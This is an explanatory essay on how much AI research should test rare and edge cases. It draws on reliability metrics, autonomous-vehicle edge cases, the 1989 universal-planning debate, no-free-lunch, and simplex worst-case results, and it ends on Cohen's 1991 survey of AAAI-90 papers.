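# How much AI research should check unusual cases

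## What does it mean to show that an AI method works in general?

An AI method is a way of building or running an AI system, such as a technique for training a language model or for finding pedestrians in a camera image. Researchers usually show that a method works by testing the resulting system on a sample of tasks and reporting how often it succeeds. No sample contains every situation the system will meet, and researchers disagree about how well a method must work in rare or obscure situations before it counts as progress. Some think the world is regular, so success on ordinary cases carries over to unusual ones, and effort spent on unusual cases delays useful work. Others think that much of the harm occurs in rare cases, and that these cases provide much of the evidence about what a system has learned.

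In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and one wrong output is a bug. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, and its developers expect it to make occasional mistakes. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) explains that they therefore measure its failure rate rather than declare it broken after a single error. They can seldom rely on theory either. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a field that advanced by trying things and keeping what performed well, often without knowing why. Researchers therefore rely on testing where older sciences rely on understanding, so it matters a great deal what the tests include.

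Much of this testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Nguyen treats benchmarks as proxies, because nobody can try every input and a well-chosen set can stand in for the rest. This works only if the system did not train on the test items and has learned the concept the designers intended. Image classifiers, for instance, recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. If every cow in a benchmark stands in a field, a classifier that has learned to recognise cows could get the same score as one that relies partly on the grass. Such a benchmark has low coverage, which is the share of the relevant kinds of situation that an evaluation includes.

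### Can, usually does, always does

The evidence needed to show that an AI system works depends on whether "works" means that it can do a task at all, usually does it, or does it in every case within stated limits.

One success is enough to show that a system can do something, provided someone can check the answer and the system did not copy it from its training data. Later failures do not refute the claim. Researchers often score this kind of ability with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

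To show that a system usually succeeds, a researcher has to measure its success rate on a sample that resembles the intended use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency, recommends test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. The researcher also has to test each question several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question. The appropriate measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, rather than pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If a system succeeds on 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its pass@4 is 99.99% but its pass^4 is about 66%.

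A single average can hide whether a model has lost ability or reliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an invented model that tries ten tasks four times each and at first solves nine of them every time. If a change in its surroundings reduces its ability, it might solve six tasks on every attempt and never solve the other four. If the change instead reduces its reliability, it might still solve nine tasks at least once, but none of them on all four attempts. Both versions could have the same average of 24 successes in 40 attempts. Someone who can check answers and retry would prefer the version that sometimes solves nine, while someone who cannot check would prefer the version that always solves six, as long as they know which six.

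A single failure refutes the claim that a system succeeds in every case, and successful tests prove it only if they cover every case. Proving the claim requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do, and usually formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets the specification for every input the specification covers. The proof doesn't apply beyond those inputs. For example, a proof that a classifier gives the same answer after any sufficiently small change to an image doesn't show how it will perform with a different camera. Nguyen adds that such methods are hard to scale to modern systems, or else apply mainly where someone can state exactly what counts as correct.

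A claim about how often an AI method works also needs stated limits. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) says that a reliability claim is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. This evidence goes out of date when a developer changes the model, the prompt or a software tool, so the affected parts need to be tested again.

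### Averages, worst cases and changed conditions

Average-case performance is how well a system does over inputs weighted by how often they occur. If input x occurs with probability p(x) and the system succeeds on it with probability s(x), the average is the sum of p(x) × s(x) over all inputs. Worst-case performance is the smallest s(x) for any input within the stated limits, however rare.

Suppose a driving system handles 99% of situations properly on dry roads and 80% on wet ones. In a test that is 95% dry, it scores 98%. In a city where the roads are wet 40% of the time, the same system scores about 91% and fails more than four times as often. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was built or tested on and the inputs it receives in use. A shift can also introduce conditions that were missing from the earlier data altogether. Koopman's *Edge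 Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a vehicle whose training data come from dry days and wet days. A frozen road is far outside both groups, while a damp road falls between them, and the system may arbitrarily treat the damp road as fully dry or fully wet.

Writers use three other words loosely. Reliability, as distinct from ability, is whether a system succeeds consistently. Robustness is whether its performance holds when conditions change or something goes wrong. Generality is the range of situations in which a method works, including untested ones. Robustness and generality need different evidence, although NIST treats "robustness or generalizability" as one property. Experimenters can measure robustness by deliberately changing conditions or causing faults. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make software tools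 time out, reorder data fields and reword instructions, then divide the new accuracy by the old. Generality includes untested situations, so claims about it always rest partly on inference.

Rabanser and colleagues also score consistency separately from success. If a system succeeds at a task with frequency p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 0 when it succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. Because a system that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, the score is useful only alongside an accuracy figure.

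### Edge cases and opponents

An edge case is a rare situation that a system may still have to handle. The best-known definition comes from *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019), which describes "a rare situation that will occur only occasionally, but still needs specific design attention" if the vehicle is to deal with it reasonably and safely. "Rare" here is relative to a full fleet, so the situation comes up often enough across all the vehicles to be a problem. It is also a situation the designers have not yet accounted for, so it stops being an edge case once they have found and handled it.

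An edge case differs from a corner case, which is a combination of ordinary conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian. Koopman, Kane and Black do not count such a combination as an edge case if the vehicle can handle it without special design work. They do count a light haze that no human driver would notice if it makes the vehicle's perception fail.

Koopman has since moved the definition further from rarity. He now counts as an edge case anything under-represented in a self-driving car's training data, which can include common things, such as high-visibility vests when the training avoided construction zones. On this view, calling an incident rare is no defence, because what matters is whether the system had learned to deal with it.

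The discussion so far concerns situations that arise without anyone intending them. Average-case evidence is of little help against an opponent who looks for weak points. Anderson and Needham (1995), in *Programming Satan's computer*, described security engineering as programming a machine that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They contrasted this with the more common problem of programming "Murphy's" computer, which Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains as one with random errors and mistakes. Knowing how often an input turns up by chance helps in assessing Murphy's computer but is much less useful for Satan's, because an attacker who finds a one-in-a-billion input can use it a thousand times in an afternoon.

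Chance events can also cluster without an opponent causing them. Koopman, Kane and Black mention leap seconds, blizzards and Halloween costumes, any of which can expose many vehicles to the same unfamiliar thing at once.

### One failure in a million

A system with an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing on each use has a 99.9% chance of getting through a 1,000-use laboratory demonstration without a failure. That chance would still be 90% if the failure rate were a hundred times higher, so showing that the rate is this low takes a far larger sample. In a service that handles a billion uses a week, the same one-in-a-million rate would produce about 1,000 failures a week, or one every ten minutes.

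Whether that matters depends on the expected harm, which is the failure rate times the number of uses times the average harm per failure.

| | Demonstration: 1,000 uses | Service: 1 billion uses a week |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm if a failure wastes one minute | 0.06 seconds | about 17 hours |
| Expected harm if a failure costs $50,000 | $50 | $50 million |

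Few companies would delay a product over seventeen hours spread across a billion uses, but fifty million dollars a week is serious. The failure rate is the same in every cell, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether a system is good enough. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses two of the same factors. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

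The multiplication has limits. The expected loss of $50 in the demonstration comes from a tiny chance of losing $50,000, and when a harm is irreversible, people may reasonably care about that chance itself as well as the average loss. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity to get a safety score, but leave that score out of their overall average because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. Exposure also often goes unrecorded. A thousand reported failures could come from ten thousand uses or from a billion, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading such counts as rates.

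Real services reach this scale. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, and The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that these shares amounted to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

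Those figures count difficult situations, and the chatbot may have responded well in most of them. It is harder to tell how often it responded badly. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain 0.5 such messages on average. To cover these rare cases, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations it selects for their difficulty. On more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time. As OpenAI points out, the other 9% does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, since the test conversations are not a representative sample.

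### The two positions

One argument for concentrating on ordinary situations is based on how AI has progressed. Researchers found methods that worked on common tasks, made them bigger, and left many of the explanations for later. If they had first demanded good behaviour in every strange case, they might have spent years repairing methods that were about to be replaced. Nguyen, who gives this account of AI's progress, wants more rigour and does not make this argument himself.

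Many valuable uses also need only one success. *On Jaggedness* (2026), an essay on the uneven abilities of AI systems, gives the example of scientific work that is easy to check, where a single correct proof resolves the question and failed attempts do little harm. When people can tell which tasks a system does badly, they can do those tasks themselves. The essay also argues that judging a very uneven system by its weakest skill, which usually seems cautious, can be risky. By the time that skill reaches human level, the system's average ability will be far above human level, and anyone who watched only the weakest skill will have noticed too late.

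People who want rare cases checked argue from the harm those cases can cause. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A record of a million tickets will probably contain no grand prize, even though the grand prize is the point of the lottery. A system may fail in exactly the situations missing from its data, and a widely used system will eventually encounter them.

Advocates of checking unusual cases also make a scientific argument. Many different rules give the same answers in ordinary cases, so success there is weak evidence about which rule a system has learned. For example, photographs of cows on beaches are rare, but they distinguish a classifier that recognizes cows from one that recognizes pasture. On this view, checking an unusual case is an easy experiment, and a researcher who skips it does not know what the method does.

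How much a system improves when its makers fix the failures they find in testing depends on how many kinds of failure there are, which neither side can assume. In an example from Koopman (2018), a vehicle meets one dangerous surprise per million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles. If the surprises come in 100 equally common kinds, the makers see each kind about ten times and can hope to fix them all. If they come in 100,000 kinds, the makers see about 1% of them, and fixing every one they saw improves the vehicle only to one surprise per 1.01 million miles. Engineers call this second case a long tail, meaning many kinds of event that are each rare but together matter a great deal. Koopman takes it as a reason to worry about edge cases, but an opponent could take it as a reason to look for a better general method instead of chasing edge cases one by one.

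### A first paper, a mature method, a product

Some of the disagreement comes from holding research at different stages to the same standard. A first paper typically claims that something is possible. Readers can fairly ask for a success they can check, the number of attempts behind it, and a plain account of where the method was tried. Nguyen distinguishes exploratory research, which looks for effects, from confirmatory research, which tests predictions. Most AI results are exploratory. Even people who care most about rare cases can accept a narrow exploratory result if the title and abstract are equally narrow.

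The users of a deployed product did not choose the cases it was tested on, so showing that it works requires a failure rate that is acceptable given exposure and severity, stated limits of use, protection against attack, and monitoring after release. The European Commission's *Article 15* text of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to keep it throughout their lifecycle. One paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, though not perfect, and another covers deliberate attacks. These duties are not yet in force. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems inside products.

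The standard for a mature method is the most open to dispute. Supporters of such a method claim that it usually works, and other people build on it in settings its inventors never tried. Repeated trials on representative tasks, with results broken down by kind of situation, seem a fair minimum. Nguyen cites work arguing that even on ordinary tasks, small changes in the choice of benchmark tasks can reorder the ranking of methods. The two sides disagree about whether the inventors should also look for situations in which their method fails, or leave that to whoever turns it into a product.

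## Is the world regular enough that unusual cases can be left aside?

People who expect success on ordinary cases to carry over to unusual ones assume that the world is regular. In 1989 AI researchers debated a precise version of this assumption: whether a robot could store a ready-made response to every situation it might meet, or whether there would always be too many situations.

Planning programs of the time started from a known situation and worked out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. If something unexpected happened halfway, the rest of the sequence could be useless. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving the planner a goal but no starting point. The planner would produce a "universal plan", which pairs each anticipated situation with a reaction. The robot reads its sensors, looks up its current situation, takes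 one action and reads its sensors again. In Schoppers's example, a baby keeps moving the blocks that a robot is trying to stack. The robot doesn't have to make a new plan each time, because the universal plan already covers the blocks' new positions.

### Ginsberg's counting argument

In *Universal Planning* (*AI Magazine*, Vol. 10 No. 4, 1989), Matthew Ginsberg argued that almost all universal plans are too large to store. He counted the possible plans and the small circuits that might hold them, and found far too few circuits.

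If a robot has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and every combination of readings can occur, it can face 2^n situations. The simplest kind of plan specifies only whether the robot acts in each situation, so there are 2^(2^n) possible plans. With three sensors, there are 8 situations and 256 plans. With twenty, there are about a million situations, and the number of plans has more than 315,000 digits.

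Ginsberg's circuits consist of logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. A gate produces a 0 or a 1 for each of its four input combinations, so there are 16 types of gate. Each gate input can come from any sensor or any gate, and so can the final signal that determines whether the robot acts. A circuit with n sensors and g gates has 2g gate inputs and one final signal, so there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1) circuits. With 20 sensors, there are fewer than 2^306,000 circuits of up to 10,000 gates, but there are 2^1,048,576 plans. Even if every circuit held a different plan, the circuits would hold fewer than one in every 2^742,000 plans.

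The size of a typical plan therefore grows exponentially with the number of sensors. By this count, such a plan needs about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, 20 million for 30 and 7 × 10^27 for 100. Ginsberg also showed that it doesn't help to accept an approximate plan, such as one that moves a robot's arm 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, because even deciding whether to act needs exponentially many gates.

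The count applies to a typical plan out of all possible plans, most of which match situations to actions with no pattern. Ginsberg accepted that a useful plan might be far smaller, but he thought Schoppers should have given a reason to believe it, and he offered examples that suggested otherwise. A chess player who sees how to win the opponent's queen can stop planning there, whereas a universal plan must contain a reply to every move the opponent might make. Moving one piece by a single square can also change the best move completely, so neighbouring entries in the plan need not be similar. In the baby example, a person whose first block has moved twice might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice could depend on whose baby it is.

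Ginsberg accepted that designers could plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies, "or even for all the vaguely likely ones", but he objected to preparing for everything. He thought that when something sufficiently unexpected happens, a robot has to work out what to do on the spot, or its abilities will be permanently limited.

Ginsberg noticed that the counting argument also threatened his own position, because a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. He answered that people solve planning problems by figuring out what to do, and that a machine might do the same if its environment behaves predictably, so his position also depended on the world being regular.

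### A program with 152 gates

David Chapman used that admission in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989). He pointed out that the count applies to any function of many inputs, not only to a robot's. It would equally prove that vision is impossible, because a picture has many pixels, or that a business cannot process its records. Both tasks are feasible because they are not arbitrary functions. Many conceivable inputs never occur, and a program can group the rest and treat all the inputs in a group alike.

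Chapman's other reply was that a program that keeps track of a few things may need much less circuitry than a universal plan, which responds only to the current sensor readings. He cited John Tsotsos's result that vision without memory, and with no limits on what the picture might contain, takes an exponential amount of circuitry. A small amount of memory reduces this to an amount proportional to the number of pixels.

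Ginsberg's test problem was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have 9!, or 362,880, possible orders, and a universal plan seems to need an entry for each. In one day Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that solves the more general problem of copying whatever stack of blocks is furthest to the right. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have 45!, or about 10^56, configurations. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them, and its decision-making part is a circuit of 152 gates.

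The circuit receives its information from a simulated visual system with a handful of movable markers. For each marker, the visual system reports whether it is over a block, the table or empty space, and gives the letter if there is a block. It also reports whether two markers are in the same place. Blockhead uses them as follows:

1. It puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the table and back up one block, and then jumps it from stack to stack until there is nothing further to the right. The marker is now at the bottom of the stack to copy.
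2. It finds another block with the same letter and puts a second marker on it.
3. It moves a third marker from there to the top of the pile. If the second and third markers are in different places, something is lying on the block it wants, so it moves junk from the pile onto the table and checks again.
4. Once the block is clear, it adds the block to the copy.
5. It moves the first marker up one block. If that place is empty, the copy is finished. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

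The circuit never needs to register the whole arrangement. To dig out a block, it has to find the top of the pile, but it doesn't matter which blocks are in the way. Listing every block's position distinguishes 10^56 cases, almost all of which call for the same few decisions. Chapman could establish this by going through the procedure and seeing that it never depends on the details that vary. Trying every case would take about 4 × 10^39 years at a billion tests a second.

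The figure of 152 gates somewhat understates the computation Blockhead needs, because it leaves out the visual system, which does much of the processing. The visual system was also simulated, and read the positions of the blocks from the simulation's own data instead of from an image. Ginsberg had already complained that Nils Nilsson, another researcher, solved the fruitcake problem only by inventing sensors for it, including one that reported which block to move first. This complaint applies less to Chapman, because his markers would be useful for many tasks and he cites evidence that human vision has similar operations. He does not discuss what would happen if Schoppers's baby moved a block after Blockhead had marked it.

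Chapman acknowledged that Pengi, a program he and Philip Agre had built to play a video game, works in only one domain, does not improve with practice, and is "blind in the face of certain sorts of novel situations". He regarded these as faults of the program rather than the general approach, and thought further research on learning might fix them. But Pengi shares its architecture with Blockhead, which handles everything in its world. The difference must therefore come from the two worlds and from what Chapman and Agre built into each program.

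### Storing answers and storing rules

Schoppers (1989) defended universal plans on more practical grounds in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*. He described them as a cache, a store of answers worked out in advance, which takes up space but reduces the average time needed to choose a response. He thought Ginsberg went to one extreme by relying on thinking time and refusing to use space, and he argued for using more space without going to the opposite extreme.

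In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) began by agreeing that some researchers wanted plans that specify an action in every situation, while others used plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He directed his counting argument at the first group. The second kind of plan is consistent with what he had said, provided the robot can do something sensible in situations the plan doesn't cover.

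Five years later, in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) gave some of the reasons Ginsberg had asked for. Ginsberg's count assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur, which is false in a world of blocks, since two blocks cannot each be on top of the other. Schoppers therefore counted possible situations instead of sensors. With w situations, the size of an average plan grows in proportion to w/log w, which is still enormous. With N blocks there are roughly N^N situations, but his actual universal plans grew only in proportion to N³. For 45 blocks, N^N is about 10^74 and N³ is about 91,000.

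Variables account for the difference, because they let a plan use a rule such as "if something is on top of x, move it" instead of a separate entry for each block. Here x stands for whichever block matters at the moment. Blockhead's markers do something similar. In both cases, someone found a description of the world that leaves out most of the differences between situations. But the robot can't detect any difference the description omits, even in the rare case where it matters.

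### Small, fast and complete

None of these articles established how far such compression can go. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström proved that universal plans cannot in general be small, fast and complete unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A plan is small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. It is complete, in the weakest useful sense, if it eventually reaches the goal from every situation where the goal is reachable. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes of increasingly hard problems, beginning with those that a computer can solve quickly and those whose solutions it can check quickly. It collapses if all the classes from some level upwards are the same, and most complexity theorists think they are not.

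The proof turns a logic problem into a planning problem. The logic problem, 3SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". There are at most 8n³ different clauses with n variables. Jonsson and Bäckström imagine a planner that can set each variable to true or false once, and can tick a clause when one of its three parts holds. The goal is to tick every possible clause. To represent a particular 3SAT problem, they start the planner with every clause that isn't in that problem's list already ticked. The planner can then reach the goal exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution, and doing so never takes more than 8n³ + 2n steps.

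All 3SAT problems with n variables have the same actions and goal and differ only in their starting situation, so a complete universal plan would solve all of them. If that plan were also small and fast for every n, a moderately sized stored table for each n would be enough to solve 3SAT quickly, along with every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level.

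Completeness is easy to achieve if either size or speed doesn't matter. An enormous table of the right actions can be complete and quick to consult. A short program with unlimited time can also be complete if, at every step, it works out the shortest route to the goal and takes the first action. The route has to be the shortest because a robot that replans after every action could otherwise go back and forth forever. In an example from Jonsson and Bäckström, each plan is valid on its own, but the first begins by switching off something irrelevant and the next begins by switching it on again.

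The planning world in this proof is very regular. It has a short description, no action undoes another, and each action has at most two preconditions. Planning in it is still hard because simple rules can produce a pattern of right answers that has no known short summary. So anyone who argues that unusual cases can be left aside has to show that the right answers are regular, not just that the world's rules are simple.

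Jonsson and Bäckström warned against reading their result too negatively. Small and fast universal plans exist where a computer can find shortest plans quickly, and both researchers expected more such classes of problems to be found. Blockhead is consistent with their theorem, because copying a stack is much easier than 3SAT. Under a similar assumption about complexity, Bart Selman had proved in 1994 that, even in a world of blocks, some goals have no small and fast universal plan that always finds the shortest sequence of moves. Chapman never claimed that Blockhead used the fewest moves, so Selman's result doesn't contradict him.

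Random choices can also help. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström let universal plans make random choices and adjusted the definition of completeness to match. They proved that small, fast and complete randomized plans exist for a restricted class of problems, although solving that class exactly is as hard as planning in general. In their comparison, neither their program nor Graphplan, an established planner that makes no random choices, was consistently faster, and no single feature of a problem reliably predicted how well their program would do.

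### The no-free-lunch theorem

Counting arguments also apply to systems that learn from examples. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, developed for machine learning in the 1990s, shows that all learners do equally well on cases they have not seen, when performance is averaged over all possible functions with equal weight. For yes-or-no questions, they are right half the time on average.

A robot with two on-off sensors has four possible situations, so there are 2^4, or 16, yes-or-no functions. Suppose a learner has seen the correct answer in every situation except the one in which both sensors are on. Two functions fit what it has seen, one that answers yes in the unseen situation and one that answers no.

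| First sensor | Second sensor | Correct answer so far | If the rule is "either or both" | If the rule is "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Not seen | Yes | No |

Any prediction the learner makes for the last row is right for one of the two remaining functions and wrong for the other. The same holds for each of the 8 possible sets of answers in the first three rows, since each leaves two functions. Every learner is therefore right about the last row for 8 of the 16 functions, including a learner that predicts the opposite of any pattern it finds.

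The general proof is the same. For any situation the learner has not seen, we can pair up the functions that agree everywhere else. The two functions in a pair give the learner identical examples, so it makes the same prediction for both and is right for exactly one. If it guesses at random, its chances of being right for the two still add up to one.

But giving all functions equal weight is a strong assumption. Ginsberg's count shows that almost all of them are too irregular for any circuit of modest size to compute. In a world drawn at random from that set, the answers in familiar situations would carry no information about unfamiliar ones, and nobody believes the actual world is like this. If some functions are more likely than others, one learner can be better than another. Suppose we know that switching on a sensor never changes a yes to a no. Then "exactly one" is impossible, and a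 learner that predicts yes in the last row is right.

The theorem doesn't show which assumption of this kind is true. Preferring the simpler rule doesn't help in the example, because both rules fit in a single logic gate. If the last situation is rare, a learner with the wrong rule will make no mistakes until it occurs. A researcher can use background knowledge to choose between the rules, or can switch on both sensors and see what happens.

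The success of modern machine learning is good evidence that the world is often regular in helpful ways. Roughgarden (2019), in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, notes that neural networks typically have many more adjustable numbers than training examples. They could therefore fit the examples and little else, yet the best ones do remarkably well on new data. He thinks the explanation probably depends on both special properties of real data and how developers train the networks. But "new data" here usually means more data of the same kind, so this success is weaker evidence about situations the data leave out.

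### Fast in practice, slow in the worst case

Linear programming offers a longer test of whether people can safely ignore unusual cases, because they have used it since the 1940s and mathematicians can describe its worst cases exactly. The goal of a linear program is to find the best value of a quantity, such as profit, within a set of limits, when all the relationships are proportional. A bakery might use one to decide how many loaves and cakes to make with a fixed amount of flour and oven time. The combinations within the limits form a shape with flat sides and sharp corners, and if there is a best combination, at least one is at a corner. Real linear programs can have millions of variables, and the shape then has millions of dimensions.

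George Dantzig's simplex method solves a linear program by starting at one corner of the region of allowed solutions and moving along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. It is usually very fast, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which it is extremely slow. The region in their programs is a slightly deformed cube, and with a standard rule for choosing the next corner, the method visits every corner before it reaches the best one. A cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so with 50 variables the method takes about 10^15 steps.

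Choosing a linear programming algorithm by its worst case would have meant rejecting the simplex method for the ellipsoid method, which was the first with a polynomial worst case but is much slower in practice. Roughgarden calls this perhaps the most famous failure of worst-case analysis. He also says that interior-point methods, which appeared five years after the ellipsoid method, have a polynomial worst case and are competitive with simplex in practice. Concern about unusual cases was therefore a poor way to choose between the existing algorithms, but it encouraged research that produced a good new one.

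For decades, there was little explanation for the success of the simplex method. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered one, which they called smoothed analysis. It starts with any linear program, including the hardest, and adds a small random amount to each number in the constraints, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Spielman and Teng proved that the expected running time of a version of the simplex method is then polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ. When σ is zero, this is ordinary worst-case analysis and the bound is useless. A very large σ makes the program essentially random, whatever the original was. But even quite small noise is enough to make the expected time reasonable.

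The theorem implies that bad cases for this version of simplex are isolated. They depend on exact numbers, and a slight disturbance to those numbers usually eliminates them. Since the numbers in real problems come from measurements and forecasts, plausibly nobody meets the bad cases by accident. This claim is much more useful than "the world is regular" because it specifies the regularity and its size, so researchers can check whether it holds in a new application.

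The theorem's assumptions do not fully match real linear programs. Most of the numbers in many real programs are zero, often because a product uses none of some ingredient. These zeros are not measurement errors, but the theorem's noise turns them into small non-zero numbers. The proof also covers only a particular rule for choosing the next corner. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher at CNRS, France's national research organisation, still described simplex as much faster than theory could explain when she announced her talk in March 2026. Her *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* (2026) presented a framework that takes its mathematical assumptions from the user manuals of real software.

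Computer memory is a cleaner example of a stated regularity. A cache holds a limited number of pages of data, and when it is full, the computer must discard one to load another. For any fixed rule about what to discard, someone can construct a sequence of requests in which the page needed next is always missing. But real programs tend to request pages they used recently. Susanne Albers and colleagues expressed this tendency as a limit on how many different pages can occur in a stretch of requests of a given length. Roughgarden reports that they proved that discarding the least recently used page gives the best possible guarantee under such limits. Under one such limit, a cache of 10,000 pages that follows this rule misses at most 1% of requests. The guarantee covers every sequence within the limit, including those no program has ever produced.

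### The November 2026 results

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that answered two of the main open questions about the worst case of linear programming. The first is about the shapes whose edges the simplex method follows. In the early days of linear programming, Warren Hirsch asked how many edges one might need to follow to get from one corner of such a shape to another (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). He suggested that n − d edges are always enough for a shape with n sides in d dimensions. A cube, for example, has 6 sides in 3 dimensions, and 3 edges are enough. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5% more than Hirsch's limit. Researchers then turned to the weaker "polynomial Hirsch conjecture", that the number of edges needed is always at most some polynomial in n and d.

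In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recounts that the open online collaboration he ran on this question in 2010 did not settle it. The new proof shows that the conjecture is false because, on some shapes, even the shortest path between two corners is longer than any polynomial allows. The traditional simplex method canntake fewer steps than the shortest path, so no rule for choosing the next edge can give it a polynomial worst case. Researchers had decades of success with real linear programs, but could not tell from it whether the conjecture was true. According to Huiberts, some expected it to be true and others false, while most would not have bet either way.

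The other question was whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm. The ellipsoid method is only weakly polynomial, because the number of arithmetic steps it takes can grow with the number of digits in the data. A strongly polynomial algorithm takes a number of steps that depends only on the number of variables and limits. OpenAI's second proof provides one. Its guarantee covers every linear program, including Klee and Minty's cubes and the shapes that refute the Hirsch conjecture. The new algorithm may still be slow in practice, as the ellipsoid method was.

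Huiberts thinks the Hirsch result has little practical relevance. By an AI's estimate that she cites, the smallest shape in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, so nobody will ever write down such a linear program. More importantly, real simplex software does not keep strictly to the edges of the original shape. One of its tricks is to shift the limits slightly before starting. She and her colleagues had already proved that simplex with such shifts runs in polynomial time. The new proof shows that no version that keeps to the original edges can do so, which means the shifts provably make the method faster. Programmers were already using the trick without that proof, and the counterexample helped explain what it contributes, even though nobody will encounter such a case in practice.

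Path length also depends on how the path is allowed to move. *Circuit diameter* is the corresponding length when a path may also cut through the inside of the shape, along a fixed set of directions. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026), published nine months before OpenAI's proofs, established a polynomial limit for such paths. The long detours therefore arise only when paths must stay on the edges.

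People who would leave unusual cases aside can fairly claim the simplex method as a success, but its failures are easy to notice. In a bad case it runs for too long, and the user can try another algorithm. When simplex returns an answer, a computer can verify that it is the best one. Users get no such warning when a classifier mistakes pasture for a cow, so the decision to ignore simplex's worst case does not automatically justify ignoring a classifier's.

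### When two methods agree on ordinary cases

In a final example from Roughgarden, two methods rely on the same regularity but differ in what they cover. Each pair of people in a large network has a 50% chance of being acquainted. Someone picks a group at random and makes all its members acquainted with one another. The task is to find the group. If it is large enough, its members have more acquaintances than anyone else, so a simple program can find it by listing the best-connected people. A more elaborate program, by Uriel Feige and Robert Krauthgamer, looks for the group by solving an optimization problem. Both succeed almost every time on networks of this kind.

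Now suppose an opponent removes some acquaintances between members of the group and outsiders. The simple program fails because the members no longer have an unusual number of acquaintances, even though the group remains intact and stands out more clearly, which ought to make the task easier. Feige and Krauthgamer's program still works, and they proved that it works no matter which links outside the group are removed. Both programs would have scored nearly perfectly in a test on any number of the original random networks.

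The world in this example is highly regular, and a compact method covers all the altered networks. Regularity makes it reasonable to hope that such a method exists, as Chapman did in his reply to Ginsberg, but it does not show which of the available methods covers every case. In linear programming, for example, there is an algorithm guaranteed to solve every case in polynomial time, but the traditional simplex method, which people have trusted for much longer, has no such guarantee. Chapman could show by argument that Blockhead handles every arrangement because he knew everything that could happen in its world of blocks. But he had to admit that Pengi, whose world was only a video game, could not detect some new situations.

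## What do research papers and benchmarks actually check?

Ginsberg and Chapman argued in 1989 about how many situations a method can cover, but few researchers of the time examined this in their own methods. Paul Cohen (1991) read 150 of the 160 papers from AAAI-90, a major AI conference in 1990, and recorded each paper's aims and evidence. He reported in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* that only four papers assessed how widely their technique applied.

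| What the paper offered | Papers | Share of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one example | 133 | 89% |
| Some kind of analysis | 104 | 69% |
| Trials beyond a single example | 63 | 42% |
| A demonstration of performance | 45 | 30% |
| Hypotheses or predictions | 25 | 17% |
| An assessment of coverage | 4 | 3% |
| Negative results | 4 | 3% |

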